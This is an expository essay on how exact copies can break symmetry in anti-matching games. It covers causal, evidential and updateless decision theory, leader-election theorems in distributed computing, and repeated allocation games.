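Exact copies with no private source of randomness are in the third row. Any tie-breaker they use gives both the same answer. Harper's chance device would help them only if it could give different results in the two rooms. But then the copies would already have free independent coins and little reason to buy one.

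Lu argues that even a perfect simulation couldn't tell Death where the man will go, because the simulation would reach the same state of indecision and the final pick would seem random even to the man himself. Lu confuses the man's not knowing his pick with the pick being independent of the simulation's. Two copies that run the same tie-breaker will make the same pick even if neither knows it beforehand, just as copied pseudo-random generators produce the same output.

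Schwarz also questions whether a causal player in the third row would stay undecided. If its indecision is sure to end in a match, being undecided is worth 0. Heads and tails each look better, but neither is stable, and buying the coin isn't stable either. Causal decision theory then permits no choice and no state of indecision. Schwarz suggests that the theory may give no advice here, or may need another rule for ranking unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by the payoff the player could expect while in it, the best state is having decided to buy the coin.

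That rule would keep the causal player from scoring 0, but only by recommending an option that ranks below another by the theory's own calculations. In a later post, Schwarz also doubts that deliberation avoids the problem. He imagines that Death has a sister who will kill the man immediately if he ends up unsure what to do, while Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time. The man should presumably commit to one city, although neither choice is ratifiable.

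Other philosophers use deliberation to bring evidential theory closer to causal theory. A player can notice its own inclination before acting, a feeling known as a "tickle". Once it knows its inclination, the action itself may provide no further evidence about the predictor, and the two theories then agree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's version of this idea, which builds on Skyrms's models. Deliberation always leads to one conclusion in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about predictors, but in Death in Damascus, reconciling the two theories requires further, questionable assumptions.

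Even when a player knows its own inclination, its action can still be evidence of what an exact copy will do. Suppose the player knows that both inclinations are perfectly balanced. If both players then use the same tie-breaker, the player's action completely reveals its copy's, so the evidential value of heads is still 0.

### When acting alike helps

The fact that copies choose alike is bad news in the anti-matching game, but it is good news in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two players who reason identically sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect:

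| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table shows the player's own payoff. Whatever the twin does, defecting earns the player $1,000 more, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Twins who follow it both defect and get $1,000 each. Players who follow evidential decision theory, functional decision theory or superrationality conclude that their twins will cooperate if they do, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

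In the strictest version, the twins are copies of one deterministic computer program, each running in its own simulation with the same inputs. They may be so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen. Neither twin can affect the other, but they will choose alike, so only two of the four cells are possible, and one is worth a thousand times as much as the other.

Oesterheld adapts a version for twenty people from Hofstadter. Each player can give everyone else $2 by replying "C" or take $5 by replying "D". Replying "D" always leaves a player $5 better off, but everyone gets $38 if all reply "C" and only $5 if all reply "D". If the other nineteen are exact copies in identical circumstances, the argument for "D" looks much weaker, even though no player can influence the others.

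A player who accepts that its copy will act as it does considers only the cells in which both act alike, and picks the best of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, those cells contain $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the player gets $1,000,000. In the penny games, the same inference leads to certain success at matching and, without coins to flip, certain failure at anti-matching. The inference is equally sound in each game, and the results differ because the payoffs for acting alike differ.

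Causal decision theory goes wrong differently in the two games. Its advice in the prisoner's dilemma is stable, because defecting pays $1,000 more however likely the player thinks the copy is to defect, but its advice in the anti-matching game changes as soon as the player accepts it.

### Copies and strangers

The value of a coin depends on who is in the other room. In the table below, a stranger is someone whose choice is independent of the player's and equally likely to be heads or tails. The figures are chances of winning, before the price of any coin:

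| Other player | Game | No coins | Each player tosses a fair coin | Most that a coin is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Matching | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Copy | Anti-matching | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Stranger | Matching | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Stranger | Anti-matching | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The last column gives the value to an evidential, superrational or functional player. A coin is worth buying only in the anti-matching game against a copy.

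A causal player assigns zero value to a coin in all four rows. It calculates that value from its credence about the other penny, and considers whether the other player is a copy only as evidence for that credence. This is the right way to treat a stranger. It also does no harm to copies in the matching game, since they win whichever face they pick.

In practice, a player may not know whether its opponent is an exact copy or a stranger. Suppose it thinks the opponent is a copy with probability *m*. An evidential player then values heads or tails at (1 − *m*)/2 in the anti-matching game and a coin at ½ − *c*, so it should pay up to *m*/2 for the coin. If it is 20% sure that it faces a copy, it should pay up to 0.1. The same calculation gives the value of a better random generator to a player whose current one may be shared with its opponent.

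Some copies have the same probability of making each choice but can still choose differently. For example, two runs of one language model on the same prompt have the same probability of answering "heads", but if each run draws its answer at random and independently, one can answer "heads" and the other "tails".

If such a player knows its probability *p* of showing heads, evidential and causal theory agree. Its own draw is no further evidence about the copy's draw, so heads is worth 1 − *p* under both theories. They disagree again if the player is unsure of *p*. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Before acting, the player expects the copy to show heads half the time. If the player then shows heads, *p* is probably 0.8, and the chance that the copy shows heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An evidential player therefore values heads at only 0.32 and would pay up to 0.18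 for a fair coin. The case for buying a coin is strongest when the copies' choices are sure to match, and it weakens as each choice depends more on that copy's own randomness.

### A faulty theory or bad options?

Without a coin, two copies score 0 whatever decision theory they follow. The score results from the options available to them, so it isn't evidence against any theory.

With slightly different payoffs, the theories give different advice even without a coin. In Schwarz's puzzle about duplicates, both players get 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and 0 if both choose option 1. Deterministic duplicates always choose the same option, so they can get only 1 or 0. Evidential and functional players therefore choose option 2 and get 1. A causal player with credence *q* that its duplicate will choose option 1 values option 1 at 2(1 − *q*) and option 2 at 1 + *q*. It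 prefers option 1 whenever *q* is below ⅓, and both duplicates then get 0. Schwarz is sympathetic to causal theory but finds the evidential answer more intuitive here than in Newcomb's problem.

His puzzle also shows what the causal theory gets right. The causal player's deliberation would settle at *q* = ⅓, where both options are worth 4/3. If each player used its own random source to choose option 1 with that probability, they would average 4/3, the most any shared strategy can earn. The formula is the same as in the absent-minded driver problem. The causal player goes wrong only when it and its duplicate resolve their indecision in the same way.

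When a coin is for sale in the anti-matching game, causal copies could get more than 0, but they don't. Lu's defence is that Death has put the player in a bad situation, and that rationality requires only making the best of it. Joyce gave a similar defence in Newcomb's problem, where a player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. Causal players take both boxes and usually get $1,000. Their opaque box was already empty when they chose, so taking it alone would have left them with nothing, and $1,000 was the most they could get.

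That defence is much weaker for copies. If two causal players both show heads, each would have won by showing tails, and buying the coin would have won half the time. Given the other player's penny, only buying a coin that then landed heads would have been worse. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can look inside them afterwards without regret, but a causal copy that looks in the other room will always wish it had acted differently.

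Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts this consequence and argues that a player can rationally choose an action it knows it will regret, as long as the action maximises causal expected utility given all the player's evidence about what its actions are likely to cause. This position is consistent, but its defenders can claim only that the player reasoned correctly from what it knew before choosing, not that it made the best of its situation. The dispute is about whether the player was entitled to ignore that its copy would choose the same way.

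Lu tries to support the causal verdict with an example about a penalty kick. A goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties decides which way to dive as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. The kicker has a gadget that will randomize the direction of the kick but leave a small scar. Lu thinks the kicker shouldn't use it, because the goalkeeper has already decided. But if the goalkeeper's record holds up, kickers score about 1% of the time without the gadget and about half the time with it. Most people who believed those figures would probably use the gadget despite the scar.

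A game could also be rigged against a theory, for example by fining anyone who reasons causally, but the fine would not be a reason to fault the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem is unfair if it punishes players for how they decide, but not if the outcome depends only on what they do or would do. The anti-matching game passes this test, since the payoffs depend only on the pennies and the price of any coins.

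Functional decision theory has a difficulty too, because a player who follows it has to imagine their decision procedure giving an output that the procedure may be logically unable to give. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the theory, concedes that a full version would need an account of such hypotheticals and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as linked. The second question is easy for exact copies, because their procedures are identical. The first remains open, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the claim that two identical programs will give the same answer.

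The causal theory's advice also depends on when the player decides, which is a challenge for the theory. If the player chooses before being copied and its choice binds both copies, its action causes what happens in both rooms. Even a causal player then values heads and tails at 0 and the coins at ½ − *c*, and it commits both copies to buying. If it chooses only after being copied, it refuses the same coin at any price. A causal player who knew it would face the choice after copying would therefore pay to bind its copies in advance.

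## Messages, timing and repeated play

So far the copies have played once, in sealed rooms. Suppose they can now talk by telephone for as long as they like before putting down their pennies. Exact copies with no source of chance still lose, although two strangers could agree within seconds on who takes heads.

### Why talking doesn't help without coins

The eastern copy says, "I'll take heads, you take tails." The western copy says the same words at the same moment, so each receives the message it sent. They might have a rule for this, such as "if we both ask for heads, I give way", but then both give way and show tails.

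For the two robots and two charging bays, Qi and colleagues consider the rule "go left if the other robot goes right, and right if it goes left". It works if one robot follows the rule and the other simply picks a bay. If both follow it, only the two winning pairs of choices satisfy it for both. But each robot needs to know the other's choice before making its own, so the rule alone doesn't get them to either pair.

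To get from the rule to a choice, Qi and colleagues give each robot a number that they call its opinion. A robot with a positive opinion goes to one bay, and a robot with a negative opinion goes to the other. Before the robots move, their opinions *z*₁ and *z*₂ influence each other for a while. The first changes at the rate

−3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂)),

and the second follows the same formula with the subscripts swapped. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and turns 0 into 0. If *z*₁ is slightly larger than *z*₂, the formula pushes the opinions apart until one is near 1 and the other near −1. A small gap grows about 3 million times larger in each unit of time, so a difference of a billionth becomes a firm decision in about a unit and a half.

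Qi and colleagues present this as a way for robots with identical strategies to act differently. They are right about real robots, whose opinions will hardly ever be exactly equal, because the formula magnifies an existing difference, as the doubling dials do. But it can't create a difference. If the opinions start out exactly equal, the tanh term is 0 for both, the opinions shrink towards 0 together, and the robots go to the same bay.

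### Angluin's theorem

Computer scientists met the same obstacle when they asked how identical machines in a network could choose a leader. In leader election, every machine must eventually declare itself "leader" or "not leader", and exactly one must be the leader. For two machines, this is equivalent to the anti-matching game, because a leader can show heads while the other machine shows tails, and two machines that show different faces can make the one showing heads the leader.

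In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical machines in a ring can't elect a leader by any deterministic procedure. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, gives a short proof for machines that work in rounds. In each round, every machine sends messages to its neighbours, reads the messages that arrive, and computes its new state. The machines have no names, run the same program and start in the same state. The proof goes round by round:

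1. Before the first round, all the machines are in the same state.
2. Suppose they are all in the same state after some round. In the next round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages. They then do the same computation and end up in the same new state.
3. They are therefore in the same state after every round. If one of them ever declares itself the leader, they all do.

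This is the argument about the two symmetrical rooms with messages added. It holds for messages of any length and any number of rounds, whether or not the machines know how many of them are in the ring.

The theorem can apply even when the machines are not all alike. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell Angluin's argument for a ring of four in which only machines opposite each other are always in the same state. If one becomes a leader, so does the one opposite, and the ring has two leaders. Aspnes's lecture notes, *Leader election*, give the general version. Two machines are equivalent if they run the same program and their corresponding neighbours are equivalent. If every machine has at least one equivalent that starts in the same state, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a single leader.

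Machines in a ring can still agree on many things. Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*, suppose each machine starts with an input, such as 0 or 1, and knows the size of the ring. They can pass their inputs around until each machine has a complete list, starting from its own position. They can then all compute the total, or whether every input is 1. If the machines agree on which way is clockwise, they can compute any function whose value stays the same when the inputs all move one place round the ring. These are matching tasks, in which every machine has to reach the same answer.

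Attiya and colleagues also describe a task that contains an anti-matching game. Each machine in a ring labels one neighbour "left" and the other "right", but the labels may not point the same way round the ring. The task is to make them consistent, and any machine can swap its labels. If the number of machines is odd, they can all adopt the majority direction. If it is even, half may be labelled one way and half the other, in an arrangement that gives each machine a counterpart with opposite labels but identical surroundings. Exactly one machine in each such pair has to swap, but because their surroundings are identical, either both swap or neither does, and their labels remain opposite.

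### Networks that single out one machine

In some networks, machines can use the network's shape to elect a leader. *Leader Election* contrasts the star, in which one central machine connects to all the others, with the ring and the network in which every machine connects directly to every other. In a star with at least three machines, the rule "you are the leader if you have more than one neighbour" works immediately. The rule also works for three copies in a line, since only the middle one has two neighbours.

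Two copies joined by a cable have no middle, so the shape of the network alone can't distinguish them, but a shared sense of direction can. Aspnes points out that if the machines in a line agree on which way is left, each can identify itself by its distance from the left end. With two copies, one would find its partner on its right and the other would find its partner on its left, so their observations would differ, as they did for the walkers with compasses. In a ring, a sense of direction makes no difference, because every machine has one neighbour on each side.

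Different inputs can also allow identical machines to choose a leader. Attiya and colleagues note that machines in a ring can do this whenever the starting arrangement has a distinguished machine. If three machines hold the inputs 1, 0 and 0, the one with the 1 can lead. Four machines with the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 0 can't choose a leader, because each machine has an exact counterpart on the opposite side.

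### Can copies rely on uneven timing?

Real machines don't run in perfect sync, and copies might use the differences in timing. Suppose each copy plans to send the message "heads" and show heads, unless it hears from the other copy first, in which case it shows tails. If the eastern copy's message arrives before the western copy has sent its own, the western copy shows tails and they win. If both send their messages before either arrives, both show heads and they lose.

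The plan can't guarantee a win unless something ensures that the timing is uneven. Aspnes proves that if a deterministic network starts out symmetrical, equivalent machines stay in the same state when everything happens in step. Unpredictable delays make other sequences of events possible, but they don't rule this one out.

Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, study identical agents that walk around a network of unmarked junctions while an adversary controls how fast each one moves and can stop it or send it back and forth. Agents who meet can exchange everything they have learned. Suppose the starting arrangement gives every agent a twin with the same view of the network and of the other agents' starting positions. The adversary can then start all the agents at once and move them at the same constant speed. Agents who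 meet between junctions then meet exactly halfway, and twins have identical memories whenever they reach a junction, so if one elects itself leader, its twin does too. Dereniowski and Pelc conclude that only differences in the starting positions can produce a leader for certain.

An engineer who needs a guarantee is right to assume an adversary, but there may be no adversary in the two penny rooms. If independent chance events cause the delays, each copy's delay works like a coin toss. Suppose each telephone takes anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds to connect, with every delay equally likely, and a message takes one second to arrive. The copies then speak within a second of each other about 3.3% of the time, so they win about 96.7% of the time without tossing a coin. If both telephones connect after exactly the same delay, the copies always lose.

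### Coins and messages together

Exact copies can't use messages to act differently unless they also have coins to flip. With coins but no messages, they act differently with probability ½. With both, the probability rises to almost 1, because the copies can check whether their coins landed differently before acting on them.

In the online discussion of the penny games, the commenter on distributed computing described a simple procedure. Each copy tosses a fair coin *n* times, records the results as 0s and 1s, and reads them as a binary number. The copies then exchange numbers. The copy with the smaller number plays 0 (heads), and the one with the larger number plays 1 (tails). If the numbers are the same, each copy tosses its coin once more and shows the result. For example, if the eastern copy gets 101 (five) and the western copy gets 011 (three), the western copy shows heads and the eastern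 copy shows tails.

The numbers are the same with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the copies then lose half the time. Their chance of winning is therefore

1 − ½ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

| Bits that each copy sends | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.9995 |

No other procedure in which each copy sends *n* bits can do better. As long as the copies have sent the same bits, each has the same probability of sending a 1 next, independently of the other. Their next bits therefore match at least half the time, and the whole strings match with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. Copies whose messages have all matched are in the same position as copies who haven't talked, so they win at most half the time.

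The copies could instead keep exchanging single coin tosses until the results differ. This takes two exchanges on average and eventually succeeds with probability 1, but no fixed number of exchanges is always enough. Aspnes argues that a procedure certain to choose a leader within, say, fifty rounds would have to work even when everyone's coins landed the same way throughout. Writing those results into the program in advance would then produce a working deterministic procedure, which Angluin's theorem rules out.

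### The randomised election of Itai and Rodeh

Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh, who first published their work on this problem in 1981, extended the idea to rings of any known size. Their machines work in phases. At the start, all *n* machines are active. In each phase:

1. If *a* machines are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*.
2. Each candidate sends a token, which Itai and Rodeh call a pebble, all the way round the ring.
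3. Every machine counts the pebbles, so they all know how many candidates there are.
4. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same machines try again.

Each phase resembles the Platonia dilemma, in which exactly one of *N* players must send a telegram and each does best to send one with probability 1/*N*. Hofstadter's players have only one attempt, but these machines can count the candidates and try again. A phase that produces two or more candidates is also useful, because it leaves fewer machines in contention.

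With two machines, a phase has a single candidate half the time, so the election takes two phases on average. Itai and Rodeh's formula gives an average of about 2.24 phases for four machines, and they prove that the average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. A thousand machines therefore need only slightly more phases on average than four machines do, although each phase takes longer because the pebbles travel further.

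A quicker version uses when pebbles pass as well as how many. At each moment, every machine records a 1 if a pebble passes and a 0 if none does. All the machines record the same pattern but start it at different points. If no two machines have the same record, the one whose record comes first in dictionary order becomes the leader. If each machine sends a pebble with probability 1/*n*, choosing a leader takes about 1.58 phases on average in a large ring.

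Itai and Rodeh also show that machines can often repair an unreliable election. Suppose a procedure always finishes and has some chance of producing exactly one leader, but may produce none or several. If the machines know the size of the ring, they can count the leaders and start again unless there is exactly one. The repaired procedure never gives a wrong result, and it finishes with probability 1.

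Coin tosses can't make up for not knowing how many machines there are. *Leader Election* points out that each machine in a ring of six may toss the same results as the machine three places away. For as long as that continues, the machines can't distinguish their ring from a ring of three, and two on opposite sides may both declare themselves leader. Knowing the approximate size is enough to prevent this. Itai and Rodeh's machines can work out the ring's exact size, *n*, if they know a number *N* such that *N* ≤ *n* < 2*N*. A copy that knows it is one of two doesn't have this problem.

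### Learning from lost rounds

Copies that cannot send messages can still communicate if they play more than once, because they learn something about each other from each round. Suppose they play the anti-matching game *T* times and have independent coins. Both remember what they have played, and after each round they learn whether they won.

The copies toss their coins until they win a round. For the rest of the game, each copy keeps showing the side it showed in that round. That side works as a player number because the two copies showed different sides.

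The average cost is easy to work out. The copies lose the first round with probability ½, both of the first two with probability ¼, and so on. They stop losing after their first win, so their expected number of losses is

½ + ¼ + … + 2⁻ᵀ = 1 − 2⁻ᵀ.

Their expected number of wins is therefore *T* − 1 + 2⁻ᵀ. However long the game lasts, they pay less than one round on average for a way of telling themselves apart. If they had no memory, they would win *T*/2 rounds on average:

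| Rounds | Expected wins without memory | Expected wins with memory and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.001 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |

To win more than half the rounds on average, the copies need coins, memory and feedback. Without coins, they make the same choice in the first round, lose, remember the same loss, and go on losing. Without feedback, each copy remembers its own actions but can't tell whether the other's were different. Their choices in any round are then independent and have the same probabilities, so they win that round with probability at most 1/2. They could each toss a coin once and stick with the result, which would make them win either every round or none, but they would still win an average of *T*/2 of the *T* rounds.

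As with the two identical levers, the players must also agree on whether to keep or switch their actions after a win. Exact copies follow the same rule, so they agree automatically.

Three copies with three actions can win sooner if they see which actions were chosen. If they learn only whether they have won, and choose again at random after each failure, they need 4.5 rounds on average to get their first win. If they see every action, they can also learn from partial successes. When two copies choose the same action and the third chooses another, the third can keep its action while the other two each toss a coin to choose between the remaining actions. This reduces the average to 2.625 rounds.

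The idea of using early rounds this way goes back to Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, who in 1990 studied repeated games in which the players' interests coincide. In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) write that, as far as they know, Crawford and Haller were the first to study properly what symmetry implies in repeated games. Their own paper extends the approach to games in which the players want to act differently but also compete for the better role.

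### When one role is better than the other

In the allocation games that Kuzmics and colleagues study, each of *n* players demands one of *n* sums of money. The players are paid only if all their demands are different. With two players and sums of 2 and 1, the payoffs are:

| | Demand 2 | Demand 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Demand 1** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is an anti-matching game in which one of the winning roles has a higher payoff, so each player wants the other to give way. In the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, each demands 2 with probability ⅔. Their demands differ only 4/9 of the time, and each player gets ⅔ on average.

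If both players tossed a fair coin, each would get ¾ on average. They do worse in equilibrium because each treats the other's probabilities as fixed and demands the larger sum more often. A player who reasons that its copy will use the same probabilities knows it is as likely to end up with 1 as with 2. It therefore cares only about how often the demands differ, and it tosses a fair coin to make that as likely as possible.

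In a repeated game, the temptation to demand 2 depends on what happens after the players first succeed. If whoever demanded 2 in that round keeps getting 2 forever, both players hold out for that role and take longer to make different demands. Patient players mind a given delay less, but they also hold out longer. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that patience doesn't cancel the loss from delay when strategies repeat the same probabilities until the first success. In a two-player game with payoffs of 1 and 0, they show that no symmetric equilibrium lets either role expect more than ¾ of the total when the players are very patient.

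When players are very patient, the only fully efficient equilibrium outcome is to share the money equally over time. The players then have no reason to prefer either role, so they toss fair coins at the start and end up in different roles as quickly as possible. The argument doesn't assume that anyone values fairness. In the penny game, the two winning roles already pay the same, so the copies can keep their roles once they differ.

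Kuzmics and colleagues tested their theory on students at Caltech, who played anonymously at separate computers in randomly chosen groups. After its first success, a pair succeeded in 93% of the remaining rounds, usually by taking turns getting the larger sum.

Groups of three found it much harder. After their first success, they succeeded in 34% of the remaining rounds if they saw only their own payoffs, and in 68% if they could also see what the others had done. Random choices would succeed 22% of the time. In theory, three players need only one success, since each has then made a different demand and can repeat it. But the students might repeat their demands or rotate them, and they could settle on a plan only by trial and error. Exact copies would already have the same plan, so they would succeed in every round after the first success.

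### Programs that share their random numbers

Patil and colleagues built the exchange of random numbers into a machine-learning program and trained it on the anti-matching game. All the players run the same program. In each round, each player draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it, so the players can rank themselves. When deciding how to act, each player takes account only of players with higher numbers, so the player with the highest number ignores everyone else. The identical programs therefore process different information and can act differently.

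With two players and two actions, this method won every game, and so did an established method in which the players act in a fixed order. The other six methods scored 0 when each player took its most probable action. They scored 0.5 when each player drew its own action at random, because two separate draws from the same even mixture differ half the time.

To test randomness without the ranking, Patil and colleagues also replaced the rule about ignoring lower-ranked players with dropout, a common technique that switches off parts of a network at random. The results fell back to 0 and 0.5. Random noise inside one player works like a private coin flip, but it doesn't determine which role that player should take in relation to the other.

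Their paper describes the key ingredient as sharing random bits, meaning that each player generates its own bits and then shows them to the others. Readers could easily confuse this with a shared coin.

They support the design with a theorem about *n* players, *n* actions and *k* random bits per player. It states that the probability that all players choose different actions equals the probability that all their bit strings differ. For two players, that is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. But this is too low if the players may also toss private coins. With one bit each, the theorem gives ½, while the telephone procedure wins ¾ of the time. With no bits it gives 0, although six of the established methods won half their games without sharing any. The proof assumes that two players with identical strings must collide because they choose actions with identical probabilities, but that follows only if the players' only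 random bits are the ones they broadcast. The error makes no practical difference to the program, because its random numbers have so many digits that they almost never tie.

The trained program was less flexible than the procedure it was meant to carry out. Patil and colleagues trained it with two players and three actions, then tested it with three players. It never won, even when the players drew their actions at random. In the same test with random draws, the method that uses a fixed order won 44% of games and the other six methods won 22%, the rate expected by chance. When they trained the program with three players from the start, it won every game.

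This is probably because a two-player game has only a higher and a lower number, so the program never learned what a player in the middle should do. If it had learned firm choices for the highest and lowest numbers, the middle player would reliably collide with one of the other two. A person could avoid this by writing the rule "if your number is the *k*th smallest, take action *k*", which works for any number of players.

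The same design handled changes in team size better when the players had more information. After training with four players who had to spread out over a set of landmarks, it worked with teams of two to eight. In another task, where players gathered food that reappeared in random places, it did about equally well with or without the ranking. The players were already in different positions, so their random numbers were not the only thing that distinguished them.

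## Copies that have been given numbers

Copies that play repeatedly can each use their action in the first round they win as a player number. They could win from the start if someone else supplied the numbers. Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, described a game with numbered copies in 2010 and used it to show a flaw in the theory. In the game, someone copies a player, then tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each chooses option A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

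In the anti-matching game with player numbers, the copies see different numbers but still have the same decision procedure and want the same outcome.

### Why a number is not enough

If the copies don't use chance, there are four possible policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Each copy gets | Wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 | No |
| Always B | B | B | $0 | No |
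| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 | Yes |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 | Yes |

A copy that knows its number still has to follow the same winning policy as the other copy. If copy 1 follows "A if 1, B if 2" and copy 2 follows "B if 1, A if 2", both take A and get nothing.

So the numbers turn an anti-matching game between options into a matching game between policies. As in the original matching game, the copies can choose a policy for any reason, as long as it doesn't depend on their numbers.

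Strangers can't rely on this. Suppose their labels are a spade and a club instead of numbers, and each plans to take A if its own suit comes first and B otherwise. If the player with the club orders the suits alphabetically and the player with the spade puts spades first, as a card player might, both take A.

The labels 1 and 2 make coordination easier because many people would pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Suppose the other player uses this pairing with probability *s* and otherwise picks one of the two winning policies at random. A player who uses the same pairing then wins with probability (1 + *s*)/2, which is 0.9 if *s* is 0.8.

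### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Dai first set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The player is a program with source code *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output *Y*.

In this original form, now known as version 1.0, the player supposes, for each possible output, that *S* responds to *X* with that output. It works out what would follow everywhere *S* is running, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. The calculation leaves out the usual step of conditioning on what the player has observed, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki. The player uses its observation to identify which response it is choosing, but it still counts the situations that the observation rules out.

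A problem called counterfactual mugging shows the effect. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $100, but only if the player would have paid on tails. The player learns that the coin landed tails. Someone who considers only what can still happen will keep the $10. An updateless player considers both ways the coin could have landed and pays, because paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, while refusing is worth nothing.

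Version 1.0 handles this problem well because the payoffs depend on the player's response to only one observation, "the coin landed tails". In the numbered-copies game, the payoffs depend on the player's responses to two observations.

### Where version 1.0 gets stuck

Suppose copy 1 follows version 1.0. When it considers taking A, it supposes that its procedure responds to "1" with A. To work out the payoff, it also needs to know how the same procedure responds to "2", but that is a separate calculation, and the answer to the first doesn't determine the answer to the second.

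The numbers make it possible to win, so the copy can't be right to assume that both responses are the same. Under that assumption, taking A would imply that copy 2 takes A and, by symmetry, taking B would imply that copy 2 takes B, so both options would be worth nothing.

It could instead assume that the responses are opposite. Both options are then worth $10, so the copy is indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so the assumption turns out to be false. Treating copy 2 as equally likely to take either option doesn't help, because it produces another tie:

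| What each copy assumes about the other | Value of A | Value of B | Result if ties go to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the same option | $0 | $0 | Both take A and get $0 |
| It takes the opposite option | $10 | $10 | Both take A and get $0 |
| It is equally likely to take either | $5 | $5 | Both take A and get $0 |

### How version 1.1 wins

Dai's remedy was to have the player choose a policy first and look up its action afterwards. A copy that follows version 1.1 takes these steps:

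1. It reads its number and puts it aside.
2. It lists all four policies.
3. It works out what would happen if both copies followed each one. The two mixed policies are worth $10 and the others nothing.
4. It breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the earlier policy on the list. This gives "A if 1, B if 2".
5. It looks up its own number in that policy.

Both copies do the same thing in steps 2 to 4, so they choose the same policy. They first act differently at step 5, where copy 1 finds A and copy 2 finds B.

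The general formula appears in McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability that events take the course *E* if the player follows policy *f*, and let *U*(*E*) be the utility of that course. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

where the sum covers every possible course of events. The player finds the policy *f*\* with the highest total and responds to any observation *X* with *f*\*(*X*). A player that remembers *f*\* never has to repeat the calculation.

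The rule for breaking ties between policies must not depend on the copy's number. The rule "prefer the policy that gives A to me" breaks the tie, but copy 1 then chooses "A if 1, B if 2" and copy 2 chooses "B if 1, A if 2", so both take A.

Breaking ties at random is also a mistake if each copy has its own coin. With fair coins, they pick the same winning policy only half the time, so they do no better than copies without numbers. A shared coin does no harm, because it leads both copies to the same policy. The table shows each copy's average payoff:

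| How the copies break ties | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that ignores their numbers | $0 | $10 |
| A fair coin for each copy | $5 | $5 |
| One fair coin for both | $0 | $10 |

Under version 1.1, the copies can therefore safely use a pseudo-random generator to break ties if both have the same seed, but not if they mix their numbers into it.

Version 1.1 also resolves a worry from the online discussion of superrationality, that numbered copies might no longer act alike in the prisoner's dilemma. In the twin version with prizes of up to $1,001,000, if each twin is equally likely to be number 1 or number 2, the policy "defect if 1, cooperate if 2" gives one twin $1,001,000 and the other nothing, an average of $500,500. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. A twin that compares whole policies before taking account of its number therefore cooperates whatever its number.

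### Can version 1.0 be saved?

Several people who discussed Dai's game online thought version 1.0 didn't need replacing. One objected to the appeal to symmetry because being number 1 is different from being number 2. This is a fair challenge to the step where copy 2 repeats copy 1's reasoning and gets the same answer. But the difference helps only if it leads the copies to choose opposite options, and nothing in the payoffs makes A better for one number than for the other.

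Others solved the game by pairing 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that finding a winning answer wasn't hard. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could find one just by considering what its own output implies about the other copy's.

A longer argument concerned the player's "mathematical intuition", the part of the theory that assigns probabilities to the consequences of each output. Dai had not specified how it works. One commenter pointed out that version 1.0 can win if its mathematical intuition assigns suitable probabilities. For example, copy 1 might be certain that copy 2 will take B whatever copy 1 does, while copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will take A. Copy 1 then values A at $10 and B at nothing, copy 2 does the reverse, and both predictions turn out to be right.

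A critic called this cheating, since it starts from the winning choices and then supplies beliefs to produce them. The commenter responded with general conditions that don't mention winning. The conclusions must be certain and accurate about what would follow from each option. The commenter argued that in this game those conditions leave only winning possibilities, and alphabetical order can decide between them. The critic replied that a mathematical intuition is a general method, so nobody can choose its conclusions for one game. If a copy has no way to infer what the other will do, the method should leave it uncertain.

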